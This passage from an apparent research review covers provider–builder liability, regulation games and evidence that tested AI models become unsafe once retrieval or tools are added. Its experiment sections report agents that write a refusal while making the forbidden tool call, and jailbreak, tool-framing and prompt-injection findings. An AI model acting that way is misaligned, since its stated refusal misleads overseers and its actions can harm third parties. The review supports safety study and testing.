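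In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models how much of a provider's work carries over to the builder. The model concerns safety training, measured in data points. The provider's n data points are worth n^ρ of the builder's own, where ρ is between 0 and 1. When ρ is 0.5, 10,000 of the provider's data points are worth 100 of the builder's. When ρ is 0.75, they are worth 1,000. Builders in this model do less when the provider does more, but because they know ρ, the finished product never becomes less safe as a result. A real builder has to guess ρ, and one that guessed 0.75 when the true value was 0.5 would overvalue those 10,000 data points tenfold and could cut its own work too far.

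### The problem of many hands

The share in the testing condition is the share of the loss that a company expects to pay, which may be less than its share of the responsibility. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called one reason for this the "problem of many hands" in *Accountability in a computerized society* (1996). When many people contribute to a computer system, it can be hard to tell who is to blame for an accident, because the most visible cause is often some distance from the decision that led to it.

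*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-authored, revisits the problem for machine learning. It describes the four levels at which she found it. First, a company may have nobody who is responsible for every development decision. Second, separate groups of engineers write different modules, and some of the code comes from outside. Third, the finished software depends on other software that may be unreliable. Fourth, hardware can fail, and investigators may struggle to tell whether the fault lay in the code, the machine or the interface between them.

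Machine learning adds to these difficulties because developers now reuse trained models as well as code. If harm follows, the provider may have failed to explain the model's limits, or the builder may have failed to check that the model suited the task. Cooper and colleagues also point out that many people contribute to the reused model, so the same problem arises within each component.

When many parties contribute to a harm, every company's share of the loss in the testing condition can fall at once. If injured users can prove the part played by the builder in the earlier example in only half of the cases, its effective share falls from 40% to 20%, and its average saving from a test falls to $16,000. The users bear the missing share, not the provider. People may also blame the wrong party. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study with mock jurors, describes blame shifting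 from the AI system to its user, who usually has less money than the deployer to compensate a victim.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example that would fit the refund agent. The employee who approves the last step can be blamed for an error, while whoever designed the memory that caused it is not exposed to blame. When several parties could each reduce a risk but a rule leaves one of them with nothing to lose, that party has little reason to try.

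Companies and courts can reduce the problem of many hands. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing harm through reused models as a technical challenge that people can address, not as impossible in principle. Better records of what each component did would help an injured user prove a claim, and a builder that expected such claims would have more reason to test.

### A provider, a builder and a regulator

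The testing condition treats each company's decision separately, but a provider may do less because it expects the builder to do more. *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) models the relationship as a game between a "generalist" (the provider), who makes a general-purpose model, and a "specialist" (the builder), who adapts it. They first agree how to split the revenue. The provider then chooses how much to invest in the model, and the builder chooses how much to improve it. Revenue depends on how well the final product performs.

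When the provider deals with several builders, each builder either invests in the product before selling it, sells the model without further work, or declines to use it. The second group corresponds to companies that put their name on someone else's model and rely on the work already done. However, this game is about performance, and a builder that adds nothing isn't necessarily selling anything unsafe.

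Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari added safety and a regulator in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025). The regulator moves first and can set a minimum level of safety for the provider's model, the builder's product or both. In the simplest version, safety is a single number and the parties' profits are:

- Provider: δrb − c₀a²
- Builder: (1 − δ)rb − c₁(b − a)²

Here a is the safety of the provider's model, b is the safety of the finished product, δ is the provider's share of the revenue, and r is the revenue from each unit of safety. The constants c₀ and c₁ set the cost of improving safety, which rises faster the more a company improves it. Either company can withdraw if it would lose money.

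The table applies these formulas with r, c₀ and c₁ all equal to 1 and a fixed, even split of revenue.

| Minimum safety level | Safety of provider's model | Safety of finished product | Provider's profit | Builder's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.38 for the builder only | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| 0.49 for the builder only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
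| 1.00 for the builder only | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.50 for the provider, 1.00 for the builder | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without regulation, each company contributes 0.25 and the product reaches 0.50. A rule that requires the builder to reach 0.49 makes the product less safe, even though the product already exceeds that level. The provider knows that the builder must reach 0.49 even if the provider does nothing, so it stops investing, still collects half the revenue, and makes a larger profit. The builder does all the work, stops at the legal minimum, and roughly breaks even.

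The drop from 0.50 to 0.49 is small, but a weaker rule can reduce safety more. With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 makes the product less safe, and a minimum of 0.38 makes it about a quarter less safe. Below 0.375, the provider prefers to keep investing, so the rule has no effect.

In Laufer and colleagues' own example, the companies also renegotiate the split once they know about the 0.49 rule. The provider ends up with about 88% of the revenue, the builder makes no profit, and safety again falls to 0.49. The researchers prove that, in this simple version of the game, some weak rule aimed only at the builder will backfire however the companies divide the revenue, as long as each gets some. They also solved nearly 50,000 games in which companies invest in both safety and performance, and found the same effect when a rule was weak and fell mainly on the builder.

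A minimum for both companies works much better in this model, doubling safety and raising each company's profit from 3/16 to 1/4. Both companies would like this result without a regulator, but neither can trust the other to do its part. Once the provider has invested, the builder earns more by doing less than it promised. Regulation makes the promise binding, which might be one reason AI companies sometimes ask for rules. A strict rule for the builder alone also brings safety to 1.00 in the table, but leaves the builder with no profit.

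In Tsoy's newer model, one provider supplies several builders that compete for customers, and a minimum safety level for either side never backfires by making the product less safe. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simplified costs and to their not modelling competition and bargaining directly. The order of events probably matters too. In Tsoy's model, the provider invests first and negotiates its fees afterwards, so it can charge more for a model that spares builders some work. In Laufer and colleagues' game, the companies fix the split beforehand, and the provider gets nothing extra for making compliance cheaper.

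Tsoy does agree that the provider may invest too little. Builders would collectively be willing to pay for a safer model, but each negotiates separately and the provider doesn't receive the full value of the improvement. Making the provider liable for accidents changes little in Tsoy's economic model, because the provider recovers the cost through higher fees.

In a third model, from *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026), doctors face liability if they rely on an AI tool that works less well for disadvantaged patients, and the tool's maker changes its design in response. Doctors may use the tool too much when liability is low, too little when it is moderate, and too much again when it is high.

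The backfiring result is best read as a warning about weak rules that apply only to builders. It depends on the provider predicting the builder's response, and Laufer and colleagues assume that everyone knows everyone's costs. Their model also includes no injured users, and companies have a reason to invest in safety because safer products bring in more revenue. Most importantly for integration faults, either company in the model can make up for anything the other leaves undone, whereas a provider could not have prevented the double refund even by making its AI model twice as safe.

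### Reputation, large customers and single owners

A failure can cost a company more than its share of the direct loss if customers leave. In the invented example, the builder would test if it also expected to lose more than $450,000 in future business, and the provider would test if it expected to lose more than $1.3 million. Competition may strengthen this motive. Builders in Tsoy's model invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because lower accident costs help each of them win sales from the others. But more intense competition can reduce profits so much that the companies invest less overall.

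Reputation encourages testing only if customers can tell which company was at fault, which is difficult when several contributed to a product. It also does little to reward careful builders if buyers can't see who has tested. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries in their index of 30 agents. If published tests attracted many customers, there would probably be fewer gaps. This evidence is indirect, since companies may keep their tests private. Staufer and colleagues also found that nearly all the agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. The three providers should therefore have strong reasons to look for faults that many products would share, but less reason to examine any one product.

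Large customers can more easily make testing worthwhile for the builder. If a bank will sign a contract only after seeing a test of the whole agent, the builder gains from testing whether or not there is a fault. It needs $18,000 of extra profit from the contract to cover the difference between the cost of the test and its own average saving. OpenAI's paid red-teaming service for large customers suggests some demand for such tests. Smaller customers also benefit if they use the same product with the same settings. But a bank that asks only for a security certificate gives the builder no such reason to test the whole agent, and an individual consumer has no contract to withhold.

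A company that owns both the model and the application can't leave the work to a partner. In Laufer and colleagues' formulas, with the table's numbers, a single company choosing both investments would bring safety to 1.00 without regulation. (In the "vertical monopoly" of their 2023 paper, by contrast, the revenue split maximises joint profit but each party still chooses its own effort.) The single company gains so much in this model because buyers pay for every improvement in safety.

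The testing example is less favourable to single ownership because half of the loss falls on users. A merged company would bear the other half, so a test would save it $40,000, which is less than the builder's cost of $50,000. It would test only if owning both parts brought the cost below $40,000. That seems plausible, because its engineers could examine the model and the harness together without another company's permission.

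## Experiments in which tested parts fail once combined

A builder that relies on a provider's tests assumes that the model will behave much the same way inside a product. Researchers can check this by giving a model the same requests twice, once on its own and once with documents or tools attached. In most of these experiments, the model complies with harmful requests more often when it has the documents or tools. But the size of the change varies widely between models, and some additions make the combined system safer.

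### Safe models with safe documents

Many products look up documents, such as a shop's returns policy or a bank's list of fees, before answering. In this technique, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software finds passages that match the question and adds them to the model's input. RAG usually makes answers more accurate, and one might expect a well-behaved model to stay that way when the added documents are harmless.

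*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested 11 models on 5,592 harmful questions, first without any added text and then with the five best-matching paragraphs from English Wikipedia. An automated judge decided whether each answer was unsafe. Eight of the models gave markedly more unsafe answers with the paragraphs. For Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, the share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and the number of risk categories with unsafe answers rose from 7 to all 16.

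Unsafe documents explain only part of this. About 95% of the document sets contained no harmful answer, yet nine of the 11 models were less safe with those sets than with no documents. The table gives the share of unsafe answers for six of the models.

| Model | No documents | Safe documents | At least one unsafe document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
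| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-7B, version 0.2 | 8.7% | 19.9% | 60.3% |
| Mistral-7B, version 0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |

An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers that came from safe documents. Sometimes the model put harmless information to a harmful use, for instance by turning a passage about police GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit. In other cases it added dangerous details from its own training, despite instructions to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that safety training teaches models to refuse direct questions and carries over poorly to summarising sources.

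Gemma-7B, an apparent exception, was often safe because it couldn't do the job. On harmless questions whose answers were in the documents, it was right only 42.5% of the time and refused to answer 22.2% of them. A tester who counted only unsafe answers would have missed these failures and been misled by its good score.

A follow-up partly contradicts these results. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) chose the documents themselves so that search quality could not affect the outcome. They gave five open models 346 harmful questions with no documents, with a document containing the answer, with documents on the same topic but without the answer, and with random harmless documents. Every model was least safe when given a document containing the answer. With documents that were on topic but lacked the answer, three of the five were about as safe as with no documents, or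 safer. Only Qwen-2.5-7B became clearly less safe. In one case it wrote that the documents lacked the information, then supplied the harmful instructions anyway.

Qwen was the third safest of the five models without documents and the least safe with relevant documents. A builder who picked a model for a document product by its chat scores could therefore pick a less safe one. An and colleagues found that the safety ranking was mostly stable, so such a large change in rank may be uncommon.

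Live web pages can have a similar effect. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, paired harmful requests with real pages, some of which warned against what was requested. Across eight models, even the warning pages raised harmful compliance by an average of 25% compared with no page.

### From refusing in chat to acting through tools

The early evidence on agents comes from Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents*. They wrote 100 harmful tasks for agents that operate a web browser, each with a matching chat request. For example, a chat request might ask for a manipulative email, and the browser version would ask the agent to write and send it. Most tasks ran on imitation websites so the agents could act without hurting anyone.

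GPT-4o attempted 12% of the harmful requests in chat and 74% as a browser agent. As browser agents, OpenAI's o1-preview attempted 13% and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus 11%. After people reworded the requests that the agents had refused, the GPT-4o agent attempted 98 of the 100 tasks and the o1-preview agent 63. In some logs, the agent output an apology and a refusal, then clicked the button anyway.

Those models are now old, but later ones have the same weakness. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) compared five models with and without access to outside information. With access, refusals fell on all four sets of test questions, and in most cases safety instructions restored only some of the lost refusals.

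*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six leading commercial and open models from early 2026. The models were given mock tools in six fields, including finance and pharmaceuticals, and fixed rules were used to detect forbidden tool calls. Most of the harmful requests used known tricks for getting around refusals. With ordinary instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no forbidden call in 80% of trials, compared with 21% to 33% for the other five models.

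Some models made the forbidden call and then refused in words. When the instructions encouraged GPT-5.2 to use its tools, 79% of its written refusals came with a forbidden call. A tester who read only the final replies would have counted all of these cases as successes.

Claude's lead may come mostly from trials in which it didn't act, so a builder who needs an agent to act can't rely on it. In 74% of its trials with ordinary instructions, Claude used no tools, which automatically counted as safe. Among trials with at least one tool call, all six models scored between 11% and 24%.

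Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, isolated the effect of moving from chat to tools more directly. They wrote 2,304 prompts for five open models. Of the harmful requests that a model had refused in chat, between 10% and 52% led to an unsafe tool call when tools were available, depending on the model. The model with the lowest rate, Command R 7B, used tools for only 11% of harmful requests, but all of those calls were unsafe.

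*Tool-Framing Bypasses LLM Safety* compares 1,040 pairs of matched prompts. Recasting a harmful request as a series of tool operations cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's refusal rate from 80.7% to 69.9%, and that of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b from 85.2% to 45.0%. A builder relying on chat scores would have overestimated how often either model refuses as an agent, but by much more for gpt-oss-20b.

### Why refusals weaken

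An agent's input is usually much longer than a chat message because it includes instructions, web pages and a record of earlier actions. Length alone doesn't seem to be the main cause. Kumar and colleagues put a Wikipedia page of about 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in front of the chat requests, and only Gemini 1.5 became more compliant. Indira Saravanan and Fraser found that models were safer with random documents than with none, partly because the models often answered that the documents lacked the information. An and colleagues found that adding more documents made unsafe answers more likely, but their documents were relevant to the questions.

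The format of the task matters more. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) moved eight open models from chat to tool use one step at a time while keeping the harmful request the same. The table gives refusal rates for four of the models.

| Model | Plain chat | Told it is an agent, no tools | Tools visible, told to reply in words | Told to use the tools |
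|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 78.0% |

Telling a model that it was an agent had little effect on how often it refused. Refusals fell when the model could see the tools, even though it still had to answer in words, and fell again when the instructions told it to act. Refusal rates across the four models ranged from 89% to 97% in chat, but from 10% to 78% when the models were acting.

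Rodríguez and colleagues also found that they could still detect harmful requests from the models' internal activity, but in the tool setting the signal of harm had to be much stronger before the model refused. In a compatible result, Gupta and colleagues found that an internal signal linked to refusal was weaker in four of their five models when tools were present. Restoring that signal to its chat level prevented 13% to 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model. It did so mostly by stopping the model from using tools at all, so it would be a crude way to repair an agent.

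The order of steps also affects compliance with harmful requests. Nawal and colleagues rated answers from 1, a safe refusal, to 5, full compliance with the harmful request. The average was 2.66 when the agent fetched a page and answered in a single step, and 2.44 when it received the harmful request after fetching the page. The difference was modest, but it was statistically significant for seven of the eight models.

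None of these mechanisms requires anyone to tamper with the tools or documents. Prompt injection is another mechanism, which arises because the model receives instructions and tool results in the same block of text and may treat a sentence on a web page as a command. A chat test without outside content can't reveal this weakness.

Errors can also pass from step to step. Neumann and Singh describe a hypothetical support chatbot for a company's employees. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed, a database adds their recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and a separate AI service classifies the case as a mental health crisis. The chatbot then responds as if there were a crisis, and the employee's passing stress ends up in a formal report, even though each component has done roughly what its maker intended.

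Small error rates add up in the same way. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and errors are independent, it will complete a 20-step task without a mistake only 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). Cartagena and Teixeira cite research in which attackers combined individually harmless tool calls into harmful sequences with over 90% success. A test that checks one call at a time would pass every step of such a sequence.

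### Additions that make the product safer

A builder can add controls that work even when the model attempts something forbidden. Cartagena and Teixeira tested software that checks each tool request against fixed rules, blocks forbidden requests and removes personal data from the results. The models attempted forbidden calls about as often with the software as without it. But the share of trials in which a model made a forbidden call and revealed personal data fell by 6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 31 for the Chinese model GLM-4.7. Tests of the models alone would have made these products look more dangerous than they were.

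Narrow permissions work much the same way. If the refund agent can't pay out more than $50, a single mistake can cost at most $50, whatever the model outputs. An approval step can also stop a bad request if the employee reads what she approves.

Other additions change how the agent behaves. *AgentBoundary* (2026) uses 2,787 families of related tasks to test whether agents finish authorised work while blocking harm hidden in ordinary-looking tasks. No model or finished harness was consistently good at both. A plug-in that adjusts the agent's reasoning helped all ten combinations of model and harness complete more authorised work, and eight of them did so without getting worse at blocking hidden harm.

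Better instructions can help too. Cartagena and Teixeira told the models to verify that each action was authorised before calling a tool, and the share of GPT-5.2's trials without a forbidden call rose from 31% to 73%. In Gupta and colleagues' tests, safety instructions cut the rate at which refused requests turned into unsafe calls from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B. The builder usually writes these instructions, so the provider can't know in advance which result a product will get.

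Retrieval can even disrupt an attack. An and colleagues generated text that reliably got past Llama-3-8B's refusals in chat, but most of it stopped working when the model also received retrieved documents. An attacker could generate text for use with retrieval, but this was harder because changing the text also changed which documents the search returned.

Nawal and colleagues used Llama Guard, a standard filter, on the inputs and outputs of their web agents, but the agents still complied with harmful requests more often than without retrieval.

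### From test scores to products in use

The rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2% of harmful questions, but most people don't ask harmful questions. If a product received a million questions, 1,000 of them harmful, and the laboratory rates held, Llama-3-8B would give about 3 unsafe answers on its own and 92 with documents. That difference matters for a public search tool but probably matters less for an internal tool that only a company's accountants use.

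Simulated tools can exaggerate a danger. Cartagena and Teixeira's tools returned all their data whatever the model asked for, and the researchers scored what the model attempted. A real hospital database might have denied the model access. But these tests would be unlikely to find faults that arise from honest requests, such as the double refund.

The tested systems were also simpler than many products. Gupta and colleagues used a minimal harness without memory or planning. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out the filters that a commercial product would probably have, and they didn't test commercial models because the test questions would have broken the providers' terms of service. Their results show that a model's own refusals can fail when documents are attached, but not how often a finished product would let the answer through.

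The measured rate of unsafe answers also depends on the judge. Indira Saravanan and Fraser used three automated judges, which flagged 14%, 17% and 20% of the same answers as unsafe. The overall trends were similar for all three, so comparisons between a model alone and the same model with documents are more trustworthy than any single rate.

### Added software can raise a model's abilities

Additions to a model can also make it more capable than its provider's tests suggested. The position paper *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) calls these improvements "non-model gains". It collects examples from other research and reports no experiment of its own.

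Letting a model work longer on each problem can improve its results. The small open model Qwen3-4B performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini when it used a technique that repeatedly combines a model's own attempts. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, a generally stronger model, on several well-known tests by producing 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text.

Tools can have a similar effect. Google's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, was the first agent of its kind to discover a previously unknown security flaw. Data can help too. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data sets improved performance as much as a 1,000-fold increase in training compute would have. Some users have data that no provider could test with, such as a government's classified files.

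A provider's finding that a model is not capable enough to be dangerous depends on the tools, data and working time used in the test. A builder with a better harness might get the model to do more. The provider can try to anticipate this, as OpenAI did when it retrained its open model the way an attacker might, but it can't test every harness that someone may later build.

Goemans and colleagues accept that most products built on leading models don't significantly extend what AI can do. Connecting the refund agent to a payment service, for example, is unlikely to make it an expert hacker. They also acknowledge that many of the most impressive examples used models that were already among the best, so what a product can do still depends heavily on the underlying model.

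### Too many combinations to test

Suppose an agent platform offers ten optional tools. Customers can switch on any set of them, which gives 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 sets with at least one tool. If the platform also offers four models and three permission settings, there are 1,023 × 4 × 3 = 12,276 configurations.

Testing all 12,276 configurations looks affordable if the tests are short and use imitation tools. Cartagena and Teixeira planned 17,496 trials and paid about $120 in model fees, or less than one cent per trial. At that rate, running 100 scenarios three times in each configuration would cost about $25,000.

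But each new tool roughly doubles the number of sets. With 20 tools there would be about 12.6 million configurations, and the same tests would cost around $26 million. Real connectors are also much slower than imitation ones. If each trial took ten minutes, running a single scenario once in all 12,276 configurations, one after another, would take 85 days. Even that would leave out each customer's instructions and data, the connectors that customers add themselves, and the order in which the agent uses its tools. Ten tools used once each can run in 3,628,800 orders.

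Testers therefore have to choose which configurations to test. Pairwise testing, a common method in software engineering, selects them so that every pair of settings occurs together at least once. In this example, 12 configurations are enough. The four models and three permission settings form 12 pairs, and each pair needs its own configuration. The tester can then turn tools on and off across those 12 so that every two tools occur in all four on/off combinations, and each tool is both on and off with each model and each permission setting.

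Pairwise testing finds faults that need only two settings, but it can miss those that need three. A fake invoice might cause a loss only if the agent can read email, can make payments and doesn't need approval to pay. Covering every group of three settings would take at least 24 configurations. The tester also has to think of the right settings to vary. Pairwise testing would find the double refund only if someone had listed "slow payment service" as a setting.

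Testers can add the configurations that most customers use and those that could do the most damage, such as agents that both read messages from strangers and move money. Kumar and colleagues chose 100 browser tasks to balance variety against cost. They point out that foreseeing every use of an agent before a model's release is difficult, and that agent developers are often better placed to find the dangers in their own field.

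### When the model changes

Test results for a product apply only while its parts stay the same. If the platform in this example replaced one of its four models, 3,069 of the 12,276 configurations would contain a model that nobody had tested on the platform.

An and colleagues found that, with the same safe documents, version 0.2 of Mistral-7B gave unsafe answers to 19.9% of harmful questions, compared with 35.0% for version 0.3. A builder who moved to the newer version and changed nothing else could have made the product considerably less safe. In this case, testing the model alone would have warned the builder, because its rate of unsafe answers without documents also rose, from 8.7% to 20.5%.

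Testing models alone can understate how much less safe an upgrade makes the combined system. On its own, Llama-2-70B gave unsafe answers to 0.5% of the questions, and its successor, Llama-3-70B, did so for 1.8%. A builder might well have accepted that increase of 1.3 percentage points. When the models were given safe documents, the rates were 2.7% and 6.9%, an increase of 4.2 points.

Replacing a model can also make a safeguard stop working. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tests a search tool that returns a refusal when its documents don't contain the answer. With Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, the refusal cut the average rate of wrong answers to unanswerable questions from 64.5% to 10.5%. Anthropic's newer and larger Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 mostly ignored it. They declined to answer in only 3.2% of cases, compared with 1.4% without the safeguard. An instruction in the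 prompt raised their figure to 17.3%, but for the other three models the tool's refusal worked far better than the instruction. A builder who had tested the search tool with Haiku and then upgraded to Opus would probably have lost most of the protection.

The builder's instructions may also affect different models differently. When Cartagena and Teixeira encouraged six models to use their tools, the share of trials without a forbidden call fell for five of them but rose from 21% to 50% for DeepSeek V3.2, mainly because that model unexpectedly used its tools less. With the same wording, the share for GPT-5.2 was 16%.

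These experiments compared models side by side, and none followed a live product through an update. A provider's update may change much less than a switch to another company's model. Builders can also delay some updates, because providers offer dated versions of certain models, such as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o that Kumar and colleagues tested. A careful builder can then rerun its tests before switching. Customers of a platform like HubSpot's, which selects the model automatically, may not know there is anything to retest.

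## Surveys of products and developers: how much testing covers the whole

Experiments can show that untested combinations sometimes fail, but not how many companies leave their combinations untested. Surveys come closer to answering that question. Some count what companies have published about their products, some collect methods that researchers have proposed, and a few ask builders how they work. Companies publish very little about tests of whole agents. Builders who talk to researchers in confidence describe more checking than companies report publicly, although much of it relies on live use and on people reading the output.

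### Thirty prominent agents

The AI Agent Index, the source of the earlier profiles of ChatGPT Agent, Comet and Breeze, surveys products. Staufer and colleagues started with 95 candidates found by AI search tools. To qualify, an agent had to work with little supervision, pursue a broad goal through at least three tool calls of its own, change things outside the chat, and handle varied tasks. It also needed some sign of importance, such as 10,000 online searches or a developer worth at least $1 billion, and had to be a general-purpose product that the public could use without programming.

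Thirty agents qualified: 12 chat agents, 13 business platforms and five agents that mainly operate a browser or a whole device. They come from 22 developers, by a count of the list on the AI Agent Index website. The refund agent would not qualify, because it does only one job. Leaving out specialised products could bias the results in either direction. The maker of a medical agent may have a legal duty to test it, while a small company with a single customer-service agent may publish nothing.

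Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, or 1,350 in total, and at least one other researcher reviewed every entry. They worked from public documents, websites and demonstrations, and recorded facts about the agent rather than the model underneath it. They ran no tests. Each company had four weeks to correct its entries.

The AI Agent Index website now has an "Updated 2025 Edition", but its information stops at 31 December 2025, so it misses any tests that companies have published since. Readers also can't use it to tell whether disclosure is improving. According to the index's *Further Details*, only nine fields carried over unchanged from the 2024 edition, which also used different rules for choosing agents.

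### What the makers publish

The table shows how many agents had each kind of public information.

| Public information by the end of 2025 | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A security or compliance standard, such as SOC 2 | 25 |
| A bug bounty or another way to report security flaws | 18 |
| A general AI safety framework | 15 |
| Scores on tests of the agent's abilities | 9 |
| Results of internal safety tests | 5 |
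| A system card for the agent itself | 4 |
| Documented testing by outsiders | 3 |

Security certificates, which need not involve testing the agent, are about six times as common as system cards for the agent. Staufer and colleagues found no information on outside testing for 23 agents, and found documented outside tests for three: Claude, ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The remaining four presumably fall in between, like HubSpot's Breeze, whose break-in test results are unpublished.

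All four system cards come from companies that train their own models. OpenAI published two, for ChatGPT Agent and Codex, Anthropic published one for Claude Code, and Google published one for Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The website lists no product under that last name, so the card presumably counts towards one of Google's three entries. These three companies make ten of the 30 agents. None of the other 20 has a system card of its own.

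This fits the theory that testing is easier for a company that controls both the model and the harness. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also rich, closely watched and used to writing system cards for their models, which could also explain the pattern. Controlling the model isn't enough by itself. Chinese developers run their own models too, and none of the five Chinese agents has a system card, though some have research papers on how well they operate a computer.

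Safety disclosure doesn't seem to keep pace with agents' autonomy. The AI Agent Index counts 13 agents with "frontier" levels of autonomy, and developers disclose any safety evaluation of the agent itself for only four of them.

Eight of the 45 fields concern safety. The University of Cambridge press release *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* lists them as guardrails, isolation from other systems, risk evaluations, safety evaluations, outside testing, benchmarks, bug bounties and known incidents. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of these 240 entries, or 56%. The missing share was highest for business platforms, at 66%, followed by browser agents at 60% and chat agents at 44%. Claude Code was the only agent with public information in all eight fields, while the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus had it in only one.

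An empty field does not always mean a missing test. The guardrail and isolation fields cover protections rather than tests, and an empty incident field may only mean that nothing has gone wrong in public. Still, the companies disclose less about safety than about other subjects. Staufer and colleagues found no information for 227 entries across all 45 fields, and 135 of those were safety entries. The other 92 were spread among 1,110 non-safety entries, about 8% of which were therefore empty.

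Some of these counts differ between published versions. The Cambridge press release, from February 2026, gives 198 empty entries where the latest version of the paper has 227, and five agents with known security incidents or concerns where the paper has eight. The paper's profile of ChatGPT Agent also still has an older count of two agents with system cards, while the rest of the paper has four. These differences don't change the overall picture, but they are a reminder that the researchers had to judge what counts as information.

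### Safeguards left to the customer

Consumer agents tend to have built-in protections. Platforms where customers build their own agents, such as OpenAI's AgentKit and those from Zapier and Salesforce, generally offer optional guardrails and have little public documentation of any that are always on. Seven of the 13 business agents have documented guardrail options but no documented way to isolate the agent from other systems.

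This affects how much a platform's own tests can cover. Nine of the 30 agents let users choose among models from different providers, and 20 support MCP connectors. A platform company could test its default settings thoroughly and still know little about an agent a customer has built with a different model, three outside connectors and the guardrails switched off. The customer may reasonably assume that a product from a large software company has already been tested.

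Most agents rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini, which Staufer and colleagues see as an opportunity because evaluators can concentrate on a handful of models. In the Cambridge press release, Staufer also warns that if one model becomes less safe, the problem could spread to hundreds of agents.

### Measures and audits in the research literature

Researchers have mostly developed methods for testing the parts of an AI product rather than the whole. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected, from 257 research papers, 791 ways of measuring whether AI meets ethical principles such as fairness, privacy and transparency. It recorded which part of an AI system each one measures, and some measure more than one.

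| Part measured | Measures | Share of 791 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 453 | 57.3% |
| Output | 337 | 42.6% |
| User's interaction with the output | 201 | 25.4% |
| Data or input | 128 | 16.2% |
| Full system | About 22 | About 3% |

Rismani and colleagues don't state the figure for the full system, but their other results allow an estimate. They sort the measures by type of harm and report that 10.7% of the 205 measures for harm to society assess the full system. That is about 22 measures, or 2.8% of the total, which matches the 3% that Davis and colleagues attribute to this research.

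Even 3% overstates how much safety testing covers the full system, because fifteen of the full-system measures concern sustainability, such as a system's total energy use. Measuring a refund agent's electricity use would not show whether it handles refunds correctly. Only about seven full-system measures cover all the other principles combined, which is less than 1% of the total.

However, a quarter of the measures assess how people respond to the output, which a test of the model alone would leave out. A builder could also apply an output measure to a finished product. The 3% is therefore a fair estimate of how rarely researchers set out to measure a whole system, but it probably understates how many of their methods would work on one.

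More worryingly, Rismani and colleagues found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of one component to a harm that users later experienced. Only 213 of the measures (26.9%) came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result, so a builder would often have to decide alone what score was good enough.

These figures describe methods in published research, not tests that companies ran. The underlying data, released with *Responsible AI measures dataset for ethics evaluation of AI systems* (Rismani, Davis and colleagues, 2025), come from papers published from 2011 to 2023, mainly in computing. The data therefore miss most work on agents and methods that companies keep private.

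Davis and colleagues looked for audits that examine how the parts of an AI system work together. Their searches, mostly in November 2024, produced 4,259 documents, of which 58 qualified. These figures don't show what share of AI audits consider integration, because the 4,259 included 1,443 duplicates and the search terms would also have caught papers about using AI to audit something else. Davis and Moon also worked on the Rismani study, so the two reviews are not fully independent.

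Of the 58 documents, 38 (65.5%) propose or describe an approach to auditing instead of applying an existing one. Fewer than 30% cover general-purpose, generative or multimodal AI, the kinds that most current agents are built on. About a third concern healthcare, possibly because that field has a low tolerance for failure. Fewer than 5% refer to an established standard or certification.

Some audits also covered less than their descriptions suggested. In one, researchers set out to audit systems for detecting skin cancer but, according to Davis and colleagues, reported only measures of the model, such as how many cancers it caught. Lack of access is a common obstacle. An audit at the drug company AstraZeneca considered how the company's dependence on outside partners for data and models limited what anyone there could check. Only about a quarter of the documents discuss involving vendors,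 and Davis and colleagues found that model providers and integrators rarely worked together to trace a risk through the whole chain.

### How teams check their agents

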